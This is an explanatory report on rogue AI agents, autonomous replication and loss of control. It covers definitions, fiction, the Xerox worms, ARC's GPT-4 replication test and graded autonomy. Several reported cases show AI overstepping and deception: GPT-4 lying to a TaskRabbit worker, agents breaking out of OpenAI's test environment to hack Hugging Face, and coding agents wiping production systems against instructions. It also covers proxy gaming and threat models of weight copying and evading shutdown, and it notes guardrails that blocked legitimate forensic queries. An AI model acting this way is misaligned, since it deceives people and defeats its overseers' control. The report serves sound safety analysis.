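# Rogue AI and Autonomous Replication: Definitions and Threat Model

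## What an AI agent is and what it needs to run

A rogue AI agent is an AI agent that operates outside the control of any responsible party, whatever its goals. A responsible party is a person or organisation that can observe, correct and stop the agent and is accountable for what it does. Much of the research on rogue agents concerns autonomous replication, an agent's ability to obtain computing power and run more copies of itself. The usual concern, given in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), is that an agent that can copy itself can spread beyond its developer's machines, where it becomes harder to control. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, treated replication as part of a wider set of abilities they called autonomous replication and adaptation in *Evaluating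 Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023).

"Agent" has had many meanings in computing, but the software developer Simon Willison argues on his blog that AI engineers may have settled on one, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". At the centre of the loop is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. The word is used more loosely in public. It was a contender for the Cambridge Dictionary's word of 2026, and Business Standard's *Cambridge Dictionary chooses 'human' as word of the year amid AI fears* (2026) uses it for an AI system that can make decisions and operate without human control. In an ordinary deployment, operating without human control means only that no human approves each step, while somebody can still watch the agent and switch it off. A literal reading of the definition would rule out this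 oversight and make every agent rogue.

This report concerns AI agents that can take many kinds of action, not all powerful AI. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport points to AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, and Tesla's self-driving software. Both perform remarkable feats, but nobody fears that either will take up some other pursuit. AlphaFold returns a structure and stops. The driving software acts continuously, but it can only drive. A language-model agent may have a command line, a web browser and an email account, which would give it a far wider range of possible actions.

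### One step of a bookkeeping agent

In a hypothetical case, a small joinery firm pays a software company for a bookkeeping agent that matches invoices to bank payments, and the owner asks the agent to reconcile September's accounts. The software company buys access to the agent's underlying language model from a model provider. It uses the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another and get replies. Each request includes a key that identifies the account to bill.

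Between the model and the firm's books sits the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, its memory and a loop in which to act. Some engineers call it a harness. A single step follows the pattern that Kinniment and colleagues used for their test agents:

1. The scaffold sends the model a prompt: a block of text with the task, the actions open to the agent (search a folder, query the bank records, draft an email) and a history of what has happened so far.
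2. The model replies in text. It may first reason aloud, noting that invoice 1183 has no matching payment, and it then names an action: search the bank records for £640.
3. The scaffold picks the action out of the reply and executes it.
4. The scaffold adds the action and its result (two payments of £640, from different customers) to the prompt, and the next step begins.

The model only produces text. It can reach the bank records only if the scaffold acts on that text, and the scaffold can also hold an action back. In many of METR's runs, a human overseer reviewed actions with side effects beforehand, and the joinery firm could ask for the same check before every payment.

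The model also retains nothing between steps in this arrangement. It works only from the prompt, and a long job can produce more history than the model can take in at once. METR's simplest agent dealt with this by dropping its earliest actions from the prompt and saving long outputs to a file it could consult later. A commercial bookkeeping agent would probably also keep notes between sessions, such as that a supplier bills twice a month or a customer always pays late.

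The same model can be used in very different agents. Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from three models and three scaffolds. The more elaborate scaffolds could pass subtasks to new subagents. They warned that their results applied only to those four agents, and that someone else might build a more capable agent from the same models with a better scaffold or further training.

### The parts, and who holds them

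For the bookkeeping agent to run somewhere else, it would need a complete replica there. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines a complete replica by three components: the model's weights, the application code and the runtime environment, which is the supporting software the code needs to start. To keep doing anything useful, a replica also needs accounts, a machine and a way to pay for it. The test agents in *Agents of Chaos* illustrate the usual setup. Each ran as a long-lived service with a human owner, its own virtual machine and storage, and email and chat accounts through which people other than the owner could also reach it.

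| Part | In the bookkeeping agent | Who normally holds it | If someone copies it, or it is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model that chooses each action | The model's developer; for an open-weight model, anyone | A copy leaves the original intact; with no model at all, the agent stops |
| Scaffold | The program that runs the loop | The deployer, here the software company | Easy to copy, and a programmer can write another |
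| Prompt and memory files | Instructions, the task, notes on suppliers | The deployer and the user | Easy to copy; without them the agent still runs but has lost its place in the job |
| Credentials | The API key; passwords for the bank records and the mailbox | The deployer and the user, on terms that the issuer sets | A copy works until the issuer cancels it |
| Hardware | A rented server for the scaffold; a data centre for the model | A cloud host; the model provider or its own host | No copying: more of it means renting, buying or breaking in |
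| Money | The subscription that pays for all of this | The user and the deployer | No copying: it runs down |

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so developers of the most capable systems tend to keep the weights on machines they control and sell access through an API. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download.

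A provider that runs a model can refuse requests, keep records of them and close accounts, but it has none of these controls over someone who runs the weights on their own hardware. In July 2026, after agents that OpenAI was testing broke into its systems, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, tried to analyse the intrusion with commercial models. Allens' *AI models broke out of a testing environment* (2026) reports that the models' safety guardrails blocked every forensic query because the queries looked like requests for help with hacking. Hugging Face then switched to an open-weight model on its own infrastructure and completed the analysis. Its purpose was defensive, but an attacker could avoid a provider's guardrails in the same way.

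Credentials can be copied as easily as any other file, but their value depends on what they give access to and whether the issuer still accepts them. They also determine how much damage an agent can do while its owner still controls it. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) rebuilt reported agent incidents offline, each with a matched control that lacked only the suspected cause, and reproduced the harm in 89% of 108 replications. Agents on five current models still made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs. Most of the incidents with real-world harm involved no attacker. The agent was doing its task and missed an ordinary hazard. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced the harm for all five models. The paper also advises builders to keep production credentials, which work on live systems, out of the agent's reach. The joinery firm, for example, would let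 its bookkeeping agent read an exported bank statement but give it no password that can move money.

Different people control the parts an agent needs, so several of them can stop it independently. The model provider can cancel the key, the cloud host can shut down the server, the software company can stop the scaffold, and the owner can change the passwords or stop paying. The last resort is to shut off the hardware. *On the Loose* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation's commentary on the July break-in, describes it as reassuring that the agents' weights never left OpenAI's computers. If necessary, somebody could have found the machines and unplugged them.

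### "Rogue" in the newspapers

The same commentary describes the agents as having "gone rogue", as did many headlines. The July 2026 incident made it common for the press to call almost any agent that exceeds its instructions "rogue". This looser usage is slightly older, though. *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026), a commentary from March, starts with an agent whose code a software engineer had rejected.

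Rishi Raj, in *Why OpenAI's rogue agent has the tech world worried*, says the agent is called rogue because it took an unintended path to its goal. Mint's *A user's guide to the universe of rogue AI bots* also applies the word to bots that impersonate people, steal passwords or bully a developer, many of them in tests where the evaluators had provided internet access. Furze (2026), in *Rogue AI*, includes a milder case, an assistant that bumped a stranger off a gym's waiting list, though he denies that this or any of his more serious examples is a rogue AI. Schneier on Security's *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026) describes an agent that is asked to save money on a phone plan and cancels the plan.

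Specialists disagree about whether "rogue" fits even the July case. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, says it does not, since the agent had a task and did it, though it cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepts "rogue" for behaviour that veered far from what OpenAI intended, which he distinguishes from a model developing malicious goals. He adds that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to finish the task.

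Both men are talking about instructions and intentions, but the working definition is based on control. The critic who comes closest to it is a scholar of technology law and ethics, who complains in Homeland Security News Wire's *The 'War Games' Problem* that "rogue" headlines give readers the impression that the agents were beyond their makers' control and that the companies could have done little about it.

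An agent can be rogue in one sense but not the other. Suppose the joinery firm asks its bookkeeping agent to cut costs and the agent cancels the workshop's insurance. A newspaper might call that rogue. By the working definition, it is a bad mistake by an agent under control, since the owner can see the cancellation, reverse it and turn the agent off. Now suppose the software company fails, nobody keeps the passwords, and the agent continues sending payment reminders as instructed from a server prepaid for two years. The agent has broken no rule, but if nobody is left who can correct or stop it, it is rogue by the working definition. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar idea, "rogue replication", in which a population of agents keeps running after the task it was deployed for has ended, without authorisation from any principal, meaning anyone on whose behalf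 it acts. Unlike the working definition, that account also requires the agents to copy themselves and evade shutdown.

The July agents are harder to classify. OpenAI owned the machines and could have cut the power at any moment, but according to the Foundation for American Innovation, no human knew of or had approved what the agents were doing. Their classification depends on whether the ability to stop an agent counts as control when nobody knows there is a reason to stop it. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Oliver Sourbut (2026) distinguishes four kinds of event instead of using a single label. Two of them, breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of a test environment, had happened by October 2026. The other two, full escape and infiltrating an organisation from inside, remained hypothetical.

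### What a threat model is

Security engineers routinely write threat models, which describe who or what could cause harm, by what steps, and what would have to be true for each step to succeed. A threat model for the bookkeeping agent might begin with a fraudster emailing a false invoice, which the agent mistakes for a real one and pays. This works only if the agent can pay without approval and nobody compares the account number on the invoice with the supplier's own records.

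In a threat model for rogue agents, the agent itself is the threat actor, a role that a human fraudster might otherwise fill. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how open sources might reveal an AI system outside human control, calls such systems a new category of threat actor because existing frameworks assume human motives and timescales, and the limits of human minds and organisations. The study excludes AI systems that human attackers direct. It acknowledges that the label "threat actor" risks anthropomorphising software, but defends it as an aid to analysis that doesn't attribute intent.

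*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* instead lists properties an agent would need, drawn from published threat models. They include autonomous replication, persuasion, power-seeking, resistance to shutdown and situational awareness, which is roughly a model's understanding of what it is and where it is running. The list is useful for designing tests, but it doesn't put the properties in order, as a threat model must, since an agent could be very persuasive and never leave its server.

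For the bookkeeping agent, the steps would be roughly as follows. First, a copy of the agent starts running where no responsible party controls it, which requires either a copy of some model's weights or an API account that nobody closes. The copy then secures hardware, for which it needs income or access to other people's machines. It starts further copies, and enough of them survive when hosts and providers begin shutting them down. Finally, the surviving copies do some harm that a single supervised agent could not have done.

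If every step is necessary, the probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of the steps, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded:

P(harm) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so one reliable barrier is enough to make the chain unlikely. But the calculation covers only one route, and another route may lack that barrier. Storing a developer's weights securely, for example, does not protect against a model whose weights are already public. People can also carry out a step that the agent could not manage alone. Kinniment and colleagues left escape out of the abilities they set out to measure because someone might leak or steal the weights, and the agent would then not need to break out by itself.

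## From fiction to the risk taxonomies of 2023

In 2023, AI researchers began to list rogue agents and self-copying systems among the risks of advanced AI. Most parts of the idea were much older. A playwright and several novelists had described machines that revolt and programs that spread, hide and outlast the projects that produced them. Computer scientists had also lost control of a real self-copying program for one night.

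### A play and five stories, 1920 to 1981

The idea of a robot revolt comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, published in 1920, in which a factory mass-produces artificial workers out of synthetic living matter. Čapek called them robots, after a Czech word for forced labour. The robots rise against their owners and kill every human except one. They have escaped human control but cannot replicate, because one of the humans has burned the formula for making them, and they face extinction until the epilogue hints at a way out.

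Programs that copy themselves entered fiction around 1970 with Gregory Benford's short story "The Scarred Man", and appeared again in David Gerrold's novel *When HARLIE Was One* (1972). The novel's main character is a conscious computer whose owners might switch it off. The novel also describes a much simpler program called VIRUS, which dials telephone numbers at random until another computer answers, then installs itself there. VIRUS has no mind or plan, and the intelligent machine and the spreading program are still separate dangers in the novel.

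In John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), a fugitive releases a "tapeworm" into a national computer network, where it publishes the government's secrets. The tapeworm consists of segments on many machines. If somebody disables one, the others replace it with a duplicate, so nobody can kill the tapeworm without destroying the network. Brunner's contribution was this resistance to shutdown. However, the tapeworm has no purpose of its own and carries out the plan of the man who released it.

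Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) combined the intelligent machine with the spreading program. A student writes a program to take over other computers without their operators noticing. The program spreads over telephone lines, takes storage and processing time on each machine it reaches, and eventually becomes conscious. P-1 needs other people's computers to grow and would lose them if the operators found out, so it both spreads and hides.

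In Vernor Vinge's *True Names* (1981), a program goes rogue without breaking out. The villain, the Mailman, is a program from an abandoned government project. Somebody left a copy running by mistake, and it kept growing. It answers messages only after long delays, which hides that it cannot yet imitate a person in real time. Under a definition based on control, the program was rogue as soon as the project closed, years before it did any harm.

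### The worms at Xerox

A novel's influence on engineering is hard to prove, but Shoch and Hupp (1982), working at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, acknowledged it. *The "Worm" Programs* opens with a passage from *The Shockwave Rider* and borrows Brunner's term. Shoch and Hupp wrote that an all-powerful tapeworm was far beyond what anyone could build, but they found the basic model provocative: a program that moves from machine to machine, uses what resources it needs and copies itself when necessary. They also compared an earlier version of the idea to the film *The Blob*.

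Real programs were also a source. In 1971, four years before Brunner's novel, Bob Thomas at the company BBN wrote Creeper, an experimental program that moved between mainframe computers over the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. Ray Tomlinson later wrote a version that copied itself instead of just moving.

The Xerox centre had more than 100 small computers on a local network, and many stood idle at night. Shoch and Hupp wanted to use them together as one large machine. Each worm consisted of segments, one per computer. A segment sent queries to other computers until it found an idle one, which then restarted with a copy of the worm's program. The segments exchanged regular status messages, and if one stopped sending them, the others treated it as failed and found a replacement. In a worm of *n* segments, each of which reported to all the others, every round of updates took *n*(*n* −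 1) messages, which is 12 for four machines and 9,900 for 100. Many of the worms used only three or four machines, enough to keep running if one was lost.

The worms could not force their way onto a computer that was running something else, because the computer had to accept the request to restart. Shoch and Hupp also left out the software needed to write to a local disk, so that users could trust the worms not to damage their files.

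Even so, Shoch and Hupp lost control of one of the worms. They left a small one running overnight and returned to find dozens of computers crashed. When somebody restarted a machine, the worm soon took it over and crashed it again. They suspected that a copy of the program had become corrupted, so that every new segment failed at once and the worm kept looking for more machines. Nobody could tell which computers still held working segments, and some of the machines were in locked rooms. Shoch and Hupp had built in an emergency stop, however, and they halted every worm by sending a message across the network. This left 100 dead machines around the building.

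Shoch and Hupp also found more ordinary ways for a worm to grow too large. For example, if a fault cuts the network between a worm's two segments, each segment registers the other as lost and adds a replacement. When the connection returns, there are two worms of two segments each. They improved the checks inside the worms and wrote a "worm watcher", a separate program that monitored the network and could shut down any worm that grew past a set limit. After the test period, the worms ran without trouble until somebody stopped them on purpose, in one case after more than a month.

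The Xerox worms could replicate, but they had little or no intelligence. They grew out of control because one copy was damaged and segments acted on bad information about each other. The emergency stop worked because every segment still responded to it, which a designer could not assume of a program built to resist shutdown.

### ARC's replication test of GPT-4

By 2023, language models could write code and plan, so it made sense to test whether one could spread on its own. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March of that year with a long account of its risks, the *GPT-4 System Card*. The card describes how the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluations team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could "autonomously replicate" and acquire resources. In a footnote, OpenAI linked the phrase to the Morris worm, a program that a Cornell graduate student released onto the internet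 in 1988. OpenAI thus placed the idea in the history of malicious software and did not mention the novels.

ARC put GPT-4 into a simple loop in which it could run code, reason in text and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this program could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust if it had a cloud server, a small amount of money and an account with a language-model API. It tested parts of the problem separately, including making sensible plans, setting up an open-source language model on a new server, running a phishing attack against a particular person and hiring people online for small jobs.

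The versions of GPT-4 that ARC tested were ineffective at replicating, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. OpenAI concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating autonomously. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for these tasks) and did not have access to the final version, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better. OpenAI acknowledged that judging the released model reliably would require experiments with both fine-tuning and the final version.

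In the best-known episode from the test, the model contacted a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get past a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. When prompted to reason aloud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot, and it then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The Alignment Research Center later explained that it had allowed humans to help the agent when it got stuck for reasons that seemed fairly trivial, because it wanted to explore abilities just beyond the model's reach. Given that help, the episode is poor evidence that an agent of the time could have hired someone unaided, though it is good evidence that GPT-4 could invent a plausible lie in support of a task.

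### Bengio's definition

*How Rogue AIs may Arise*, published by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on 22 May 2023, argues that a rogue AI is possible. It calls an autonomous AI system "potentially rogue" if it could behave in ways that would be catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. The definition depends on what the system could do, regardless of who controls it, so an autonomous weapon that has so far obeyed every order might qualify. The joinery firm's abandoned bookkeeping agent, which nobody could stop, would not meet the definition.

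Bengio's argument starts from the hypothesis that brains are biological machines, so machines can in principle match human intelligence. His second hypothesis is that a computer with human-level learning abilities would generally surpass people because of technical advantages, such as being able to copy itself onto every computer it had access to and pool what the copies learned. Researchers already know how to train systems to pursue goals. Bengio infers that somebody could build a superintelligent system with goals, and that it would be potentially rogue unless those goals strictly included the well-being of humanity and the biosphere. Copying matters in this argument because it makes the AI more capable, and the argument doesn't involve escape.

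An obvious reply, which Bengio grants, is that people may never build a system just because they could. He gives four routes by which it might happen:

- Somebody who wants to kill large numbers of people builds a rogue AI on purpose. Bengio considers this the fastest route once the method is known.
- People give a system a harmless goal and it adopts a harmful subgoal. Asked to fix climate change, it might design a virus that kills much of the population, because its instructions were unclear about what counts as harm.
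- Researchers who are fascinated by human-like machines give them emotions, autonomy or a survival instinct.
- Companies and countries compete, people keep and share the most powerful systems, and this selection favors autonomy until survival becomes some system's dominant goal.

Deliberate construction requires a known method and one person with the means and the wish to use it, while the other routes depend on how future systems form goals. Bengio stressed that no such AI existed yet and that the language models of the time had little or no agency of their own, though Auto-GPT, an early agent program, had shown that people could turn them into goal-driven systems.

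### Self-proliferation as a capability

The same month, researchers from several AI companies, universities and research institutes, including Bengio, proposed that developers test for such dangers. Their paper, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition and "self-proliferation". A model capable of self-proliferation might break out of its local environment, evade the systems that monitor it, earn money, buy cloud computing and use it to run many other AI systems. It might also find ways to copy out its own code and weights.

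The entry includes nearly everything in *The Adolescence of P-1* except consciousness. It is also loosely defined: the "other AI systems" need not be copies of the model, and a model could be good at earning money but very bad at breaking out. METR's own tests later that year did not cover the ability to break out.

Shevlane and colleagues distinguished what a model can do from what it tends to do. Their rule of thumb was that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if it is capable enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that its behaviour goes wrong. Extreme harm included, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under this rule, a developer can test whether a model could escape without first settling whether it would ever try. They also proposed separate tests for the model's tendencies, which they expected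 to be harder to build because a model might behave well only when it recognises a test.

Shevlane and colleagues warned that a badly managed test of self-proliferation could, in the extreme case, lead to actual proliferation. ARC had run its replication test on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release.

### Four categories of catastrophe

In June 2023, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), a general survey, divided these risks into four categories by cause, one of which was "rogue AIs". An agent could end up outside human control through any of the four.

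| Category | Type of cause | How people could lose control of an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Somebody releases an agent with destructive instructions |
| AI race | Environmental or structural | Companies or armies hand over control to keep up with rivals |
| Organizational risks | Accidental | A developer leaks a model, or thieves steal it |
| Rogue AIs | Internal | The system pursues goals against human interests |

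"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" discusses four mechanisms under "rogue AIs": proxy gaming, goal drift, power-seeking, and deception. Proxy gaming is the simplest. It occurs when a system satisfies the measure its designers chose but misses what they wanted. For example, OpenAI trained an AI to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets. The AI found a spot where it could hit the same three targets repeatedly, and it scored well without finishing the race. Goal drift is a change in a system's goals over time, which the paper describes as the most speculative part of its account.

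Hendrycks and colleagues base their case for power-seeking on an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot that has to fetch coffee cannot do so if somebody switches it off, so staying on is useful to it even for this trivial job. Money and computing power are useful for many goals in the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that, to survive, a rogue AI might copy its weights to poorly monitored data centres, or keep backups in case people deactivated some of its copies. The argument gives reason to expect an incentive to seek power, but it does not establish how strongly a given system would act on that incentive. They also say that an AI with a simple, easily achieved goal might gain little from more power.

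Hendrycks and colleagues class deliberate release as malicious use. Their example is ChaosGPT, which somebody made about a month after GPT-4's release by bypassing the model's safety filters and instructing it to destroy humanity. ChaosGPT researched nuclear weapons and posted tweets, but it could not plan far ahead, hack computers or spread. They also call ChaosGPT a rogue AI, although its goals came from a person, so their "rogue AIs" category leaves out some of the agents they call rogue. Dividing risks by cause is still useful for choosing a remedy. They propose restricted access and legal liability against malicious use, but regard rogue AIs as a more technical problem.

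### What the taxonomies kept and what they dropped

Escape, spread and concealment all carried over from the stories into the work of 2023, but concealment changed the most. P-1 hides from computer operators, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues worry about a system that people know about, which behaves well during safety tests and pursues other goals once people stop watching or can no longer stop it.

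In the risk taxonomies of 2023, an AI no longer has to be conscious to go rogue. OpenAI wrote that it did not intend the word "agentic" to humanise language models or refer to sentience. Hendrycks and colleagues include a system that becomes "self-aware" in one of their illustrative stories, but they mean only that it recognises that it is an AI in a training environment. Shevlane and colleagues list a similar ability, "situational awareness", and treat it as something evaluators can test for.

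The hatred that earlier fiction attributed to machines appears in the 2023 risk papers as a human motive. One of Čapek's robots refuses to serve and wants to be the master of others. Bengio attributes anger and hatred to humans who might build a rogue AI, and Hendrycks and colleagues mention people who might want revenge after automation has destroyed their livelihoods. The AI needs no such feelings, and Hendrycks and colleagues state that power-seeking doesn't require a lust for power.

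The researchers also rejected Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the best-known safeguard in fiction. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm. Hendrycks and colleagues object that nobody can define "harm" well enough. For example, a robot might keep its owner indoors because traffic is dangerous. Bengio adds that ChatGPT had broadly similar instructions, and users found ways around them within months.

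The old imagery can still mislead people about real systems, as it did early on with the Xerox worms. The Christian Science Monitor's *The worm that invades computers* introduced them with a piece of fiction in which society stops functioning, then called the program "aggressively invasive" and reported that it destroyed whatever the other computers were running. By Shoch and Hupp's own account, the worms used idle machines and left users' disks alone, and the one serious failure was an accident.

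The same associations make real warnings easier to dismiss. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), its writer has warned about rogue AI for over a decade and has mostly been told that it was science fiction. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened a philosophy professor in 2023, but few people worried, according to the commentary, because a chatbot could not carry out the threat. An agent with access to a computer might be able to. Yet the commentary also describes AI systems in Anthropic's tests as "willing to kill to survive", which suggests the fearful, determined machine of the novels.

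A reader who expects a malicious machine may overlook a program that keeps running because nobody remembered to turn it off. The Xerox worm crashed 100 computers without any motive, and its designers stopped it with a method they had prepared in advance.

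## What it means for an agent to be outside anyone's control

Control over an AI agent consists of several powers, and people can lose some and keep others, as Shoch and Hupp did with the Xerox worm. When it ran out of control, they no longer knew where it was running and could not correct it, but they could still stop it, and everyone knew whose program it was.

### Four powers

A responsible party can do three things to an agent, and other people can do a fourth to the responsible party:

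- **Observe.** It can find out what the agent is doing, soon enough to act on the information. The owner of the joinery firm can do this if the scaffold keeps a readable log.
- **Correct.** It can change the agent's behaviour and leave it running, for example by rewriting its instructions or taking away a tool.
- **Stop.** It can shut down the agent and any copies, and keep them shut down.
- **Answer for it.** A court, a regulator or an injured customer can find the responsible party and hold it to account for what the agent did.

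Accountability is a power only in a loose sense, but it supports the other three. For example, an owner who may be held liable for the agent's mistakes has a reason to read its log.

Published definitions of losing control differ in which of these powers they include. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This covers correcting and stopping. The Institute for Security and Technology, quoted in *Signals in the Noise*, adds the ability to return a system to an earlier safe state. Other definitions refer to oversight, which is closer to observing. None of these definitions mentions accountability.

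The wording of the definition determines whether some real incidents count as a loss of control. Stix and colleagues describe a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. Under the European wording, this could be a loss of control, since the user could not reliably direct the agent. Under a definition that requires control to be hard to regain, it was a malfunction, because the user could turn the agent off.

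### Down the scale with the bookkeeping agent

Suppose the joinery firm's owner starts by approving every action. The scaffold holds each email and payment until the owner clicks a button, so the owner sees every mistake before it happens and can refuse it. The owner has all four powers in full, but spends nearly as much time on the accounts as before.

To save time, the owner lets the agent act without prior approval and watches it on a second screen. The owner can no longer block actions in advance, so the agent may send a rude email to a supplier before anyone can intervene, and the owner can only correct its behavior from the next email onward.

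After a few weeks without problems, the owner stops watching the agent and reads its log on Fridays instead. The owner now learns of mistakes later and often has to repair the damage rather than prevent it. For example, the owner can ask a supplier to return Monday's mistaken payment, but the supplier may refuse. How much the delay matters depends on how much damage the agent can do in a week. *Signals in the Noise* describes a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025. The agent deleted and rebuilt the production environment, causing a 13-hour outage that a weekly review would have caught days too late.

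Then the owner stops reading the log. The owner still formally has every power over the agent, but no longer observes it in practice, and so doesn't correct faults they don't know about. The owner can still shut the agent down and is still responsible for the payments.

An agent can also be abandoned, as when the software company has failed, the owner has retired and nobody has kept the passwords. The cloud host and the model provider can still cut the agent off, but they don't know of any reason to, and neither can correct it because neither has its instructions. To the host, it may look like any other server with a paid bill. The host is responsible for its hosting service, but probably not for what a former customer's program writes to a joinery firm's customers.

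At the bottom of the scale, the agent runs on its own copy of a model's weights, on machines that nobody can find or clear quickly enough to stop it. Investigators might still identify and prosecute whoever built it, but a conviction would not shut the agent down.

The power to stop an agent outlasts the power to observe or correct it because stopping it takes only control of something it depends on, such as electricity. Correcting it takes access to its instructions and some understanding of what it is doing. In the first half of the loss of control, the owner gives up the veto, the second screen and the Friday review voluntarily, each time for a good reason, without any failure or attack.

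### Schemes for grading autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles, and compares it with the car industry's levels of self-driving. Debates about autonomous weapons use a shorter scale. A human is "in the loop" if the machine needs permission for each action, "on the loop" if the machine acts unless the human steps in, and "out of the loop" if it acts without either. The bookkeeping agent's owner is in the loop at the first step and on the loop at the second. "Out of the loop" covers everything from the agent with a Friday review to one that nobody can stop.

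In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) divide the scale more finely, into five levels named after the user's role. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. To show that the level is a design choice, they use the same model, tools and task at every level. In their example, the user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy.

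An *operator* plans the work, and the agent helps on request. A *collaborator* shares the planning and can take over the agent's part at any time. A *consultant* gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. They can pause the agent and ask for changes but may have no way to take over. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs a signature for something consequential. An *observer* can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

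The role names can confuse readers who know other schemes. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, lists these roles alongside an older set of levels in which the "consultant" is an AI that gives advice only when a human asks. In Feng's scheme the human is the consultant, and the agent does most of the work.

The table sets the steps of the bookkeeping example beside the loop terms and the nearest of Feng's roles. The match is approximate.

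| Arrangement | What people can still do | Human's position | Nearest user role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner approves each action | Observe, correct and stop before anything happens | In the loop | Operator |
| Owner watches live | Observe and stop at once; correct after the first mistake | On the loop | Collaborator or consultant |
| Owner reviews the log afterwards | Observe late, repair some mistakes, stop | Out of the loop | Approver or observer |
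| Nobody watches, but the owner can stop it | Stop, if something prompts the owner to | Out of the loop | An observer who does not observe |
| Only a host or provider can stop it | Stop, by companies with no knowledge of the task | Out of the loop | None |
| Nobody can stop it | Perhaps trace who built it | Out of the loop | None |

The scheme has no role for the last two rows because it describes how developers design agents, and no developer would design an agent to have no user. Even its most autonomous agent has an off-switch, so a highly autonomous agent can still be under control. A rogue agent also need not have been designed to be very autonomous. The abandoned bookkeeping agent, for example, might have an approval step that nobody is left to operate, and carry on with tasks that don't need approval.

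Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another AI agent. An agent that waits for another agent's approval at every step would rank low for autonomy, but if no human supervises the approving agent, neither agent has a responsible party. Judging control over a group of agents therefore requires following the chain of users until it reaches a person or an organisation.

### Meaningful human control

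In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. Neither condition depends on how often a human intervenes. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The *tracing* condition requires that the outcome can be traced back to at least one human who understands what the system can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

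Applying the two conditions can reverse the order of the table. An owner might approve 200 actions a day without reading them or ever learning what the agent can do. This owner is in the loop, but the arrangement may fail the tracing condition because nobody who approves the payments understands them. A well-tested agent that pays only known suppliers, and refers anything unusual to an accountant who knows the agent's limits, might satisfy both conditions with far less human involvement.

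Tracking also explains what goes wrong with the abandoned agent. It was supposed to send reminders because customers owed the firm money. If the customers have since paid the firm's liquidator and the agent keeps sending reminders, it no longer responds to the reason for its task, even though it follows its instructions exactly.

The account is better for explaining why control matters than for testing whether someone has it. An engineer can check in an afternoon whether an off-switch works. It is much harder to establish whether an agent responds to the right moral reasons, and people may disagree about which reasons are relevant. The four powers are easier to check but cruder, and a party could have all four over an agent that tracks that party's reasons badly.

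### From a rogue agent to loss of control

The phrase "loss of control" usually refers to something worse than a single rogue agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves it for cases in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and people could regain control only at enormous expense, or not at all. The abandoned bookkeeping agent might meet the first condition, but it fails the second, because a cloud host could shut it down in minutes if somebody asked. It would therefore be a rogue agent but not a case of loss of control in this sense.

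An earlier edition of the report required "no clear path to regaining control", a phrase that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses. Stix and colleagues had pointed out that this phrase left unclear whether cases where recovery was possible but very costly would count, and the new wording includes them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency response plans on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". It adds that even an irreversible loss would not always mean extinction.

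Definitions also differ on whether control has to be taken away. The safety report's chapter concentrates on active loss, in which AI systems undermine the measures that restrain them. The Singapore document also includes passive loss, in which people cede control, perhaps gradually, as AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. This could happen on a small scale at the joinery firm. If the firm dismisses its human bookkeeper and forgets how to run the accounts by hand, the owner can still stop the agent at any time, but the staff will then go unpaid. Stopping the agent does more harm as the firm comes to depend on it more.

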